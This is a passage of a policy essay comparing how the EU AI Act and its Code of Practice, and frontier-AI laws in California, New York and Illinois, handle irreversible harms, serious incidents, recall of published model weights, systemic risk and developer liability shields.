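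One of the eleven factors the Commission must consider is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. The same provision adds that outcomes which harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Since a use must threaten one of those three things to get on the list, nearly every candidate's harms will count as not easily reversible, and the factor can hardly distinguish one candidate from another.

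The rule settles the earlier disagreement about hiring tools, at least in European law. A discriminatory rejection violates a fundamental right, so it counts as not easily reversible even if a court could award the applicant her lost wages. The rule treats the harm as a wrong to her, whether or not money would make up for it.

Another factor the Commission considers under Article 7 is whether existing EU law already provides effective redress, such as a right to have a decision reviewed. Article 7 excludes claims for damages from that assessment, whereas Shavell would count a well-functioning system of damages as a reason to regulate less. The exclusion makes sense for an applicant who could never prove what a rejection cost her, but less sense when a court can easily measure the loss and the company can easily pay for it.

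Irreversibility appears again in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the act's definitions. An AI system causes a serious incident if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

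It is unclear what that phrase covers. Read strictly, it covers hardly any disruption, because engineers can eventually restore almost any power grid or payment network. A two-week blackout that damaged no equipment and killed no one might then go unreported under this heading. But if "irreversible" meant that people cannot get back the time they spent without service, the phrase would cover every disruption. A fixed period, such as 48 hours without service, would be easier to apply than a test of permanence.

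One death is enough to count as a serious incident in the EU, while the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. The European definition is much better for identifying separate deaths that would never add up to a single catastrophe.

### Orders to recall a published model

The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as a measure that aims to get it back from the people using it, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal is a measure that aims to stop further supply of the system on the market. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

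These definitions depend on what a measure aims to achieve, not on whether it works. A developer that deleted its download page and wrote to everyone it knew had the files could reasonably claim to have attempted a recall, even if none of them replied. The definition of recall also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a model on a home laptop to pursue a private grudge is therefore outside the literal meaning of recall.

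Article 93 of the EU AI Act uses the same terms for models, allowing the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

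Such an order could work within hours for a closed model, as the American order against Fable 5 did. For published weights, its effect depends on who is causing the harm. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and 300 of them run European businesses that use it to give medical advice. The developer warns them, and national authorities can act against any business that carries on. If all 300 stop, the order may protect millions of patients from bad advice, even though no copies of the model have been recovered. But the order would not stop any of the other 9,700 people from using the model to make a weapon.

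An order can also slow the spread of copies, because most people download a model from the official page or a well-known website. If 1,000 people download it each day, a month of discussion between the Commission and the developer adds 30,000 copies. These extra copies matter for careless or casual misuse, but much less for a determined attacker, who needs only one copy and may already have it.

Article 93 would therefore be most useful shortly before a developer publishes a model. The Commission could ask the developer to restrict the model to a closed service while officials examined the evidence, similar to the short hold discussed earlier. The article does not require the Commission to wait until someone has been hurt. But the Commission would need to know about the danger in time, and the act does not make developers wait for approval before they publish.

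### The Code of Practice

The Commission gets some of that information through the EU's voluntary code. Developers that sign must give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before the model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can do so in another way.

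The act defines systemic risk without a number of deaths or a sum of money. The risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely as other companies build on a model. In Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the safety chapter adds six characteristics that contribute to a risk's being systemic:

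- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can develop faster than people can respond;
- it can set off other risks or a chain of failures;
- it is "difficult or impossible to reverse" once it has happened;
- a few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

Under the code, reversibility is one consideration among several, and a risk can be systemic even if its harm is reversible. This is more flexible than OpenAI's criteria, under which a gradual harm must be irremediable to qualify. It is also less predictable. The code does not weight the six characteristics, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same risk is systemic.

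Every signatory to the code must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack risk includes attacks by hackers who use a model as a tool, which seem to fall outside the American definition. The code also covers persuasion, at least where someone uses it to manipulate people on a large scale.

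The code comes closer than the state laws to treating published weights as a separate problem. Its examples of safeguards include giving access to a model in stages and not publishing the weights at first. It also asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and it counts the theft of weights as one even if nobody has been injured. In the earlier example of a thief posting dangerous weights, the AI Office should hear within five days of the developer finding out, while the American states might not hear until someone has been hurt.

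The European rules are weaker on models that companies never sell. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face may have been outside the act. The state laws do cover a company's internal use of frontier models. A developer that operates in both Europe and those states has to follow both sets of rules, and each may cover some of what the other leaves out.

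### Federal law and liability shields

Congress could replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't by itself repeal a state statute. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

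The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is not a substitute for legislation, because no court can enforce it and a company can withdraw from such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

If a federal law replaced only the states' reporting and framework duties, injured people could still sue. If it also protected developers from lawsuits, it would remove the main remedy for harms that the safety rules don't cover.

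A second Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published both documents would therefore not be liable for critical harms caused by its negligence.

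Supporters could argue that developers need to know in advance how much they have to do, and that lawsuits can't deter a company from causing a catastrophe it could never pay for. But in Ramakrishnan's example, strict liability still led the developer to adopt the basic safety regime instead of none. A developer that could escape liability by publishing two documents would lose that incentive, unless the documents committed it to something better.

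### Coverage by class of harm

| Harm | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Risk summary by release day; no recall power | Same as California | Same, with yearly compliance audits from 2028 | Risk report before release; Commission can seek a recall |
| Dangerous knowledge | Covers expert weapons help, but not public information | Same as California | Same as California | Code requires assessment of weapons risks |
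| Entrenched power | Not a listed pathway; lawful federal activity excluded | Same as California | Same as California | Concentration of power is only an example to consider |
| Loss of control | Covers internal use; 15 days to report qualifying incidents | Covers internal use; 72 hours | Covers internal use; 72 hours | Code requires assessment; models used only for research may be exempt |
| Permanent harm to individuals | Outside the catastrophic definition | Same as California | Same as California | Duties for high-risk uses; one death can be a serious incident |

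Lawmakers in the three states have mostly left permanent harm to individuals to be corrected afterwards, apart from separate laws on particular harms such as intimate images. They have done the same with large accidents that involve no crime or loss of control, and apparently with cyberattacks directed by a person. Courts can often deal with the individual harms and accidents because victims can sue a company that has money. Attacks that use published model weights may be harder for courts to deal with, because the attacker may be anonymous and penniless, and the developer may have met every legal requirement when it released the weights.

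The laws do more in advance about dangerous knowledge and loss of control, but mainly through duties to assess, publish and report. Neither the states nor the EU requires developers to get approval before publishing model weights. After publication, the states rely on police, lawsuits and better defences. The EU can also issue an order, but it is effective only against people who are willing to obey it.

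Entrenched power gets the least coverage. The code mentions it, but the state laws don't list it. Victims would have to seek correction through courts and elections that the ruler had disabled.
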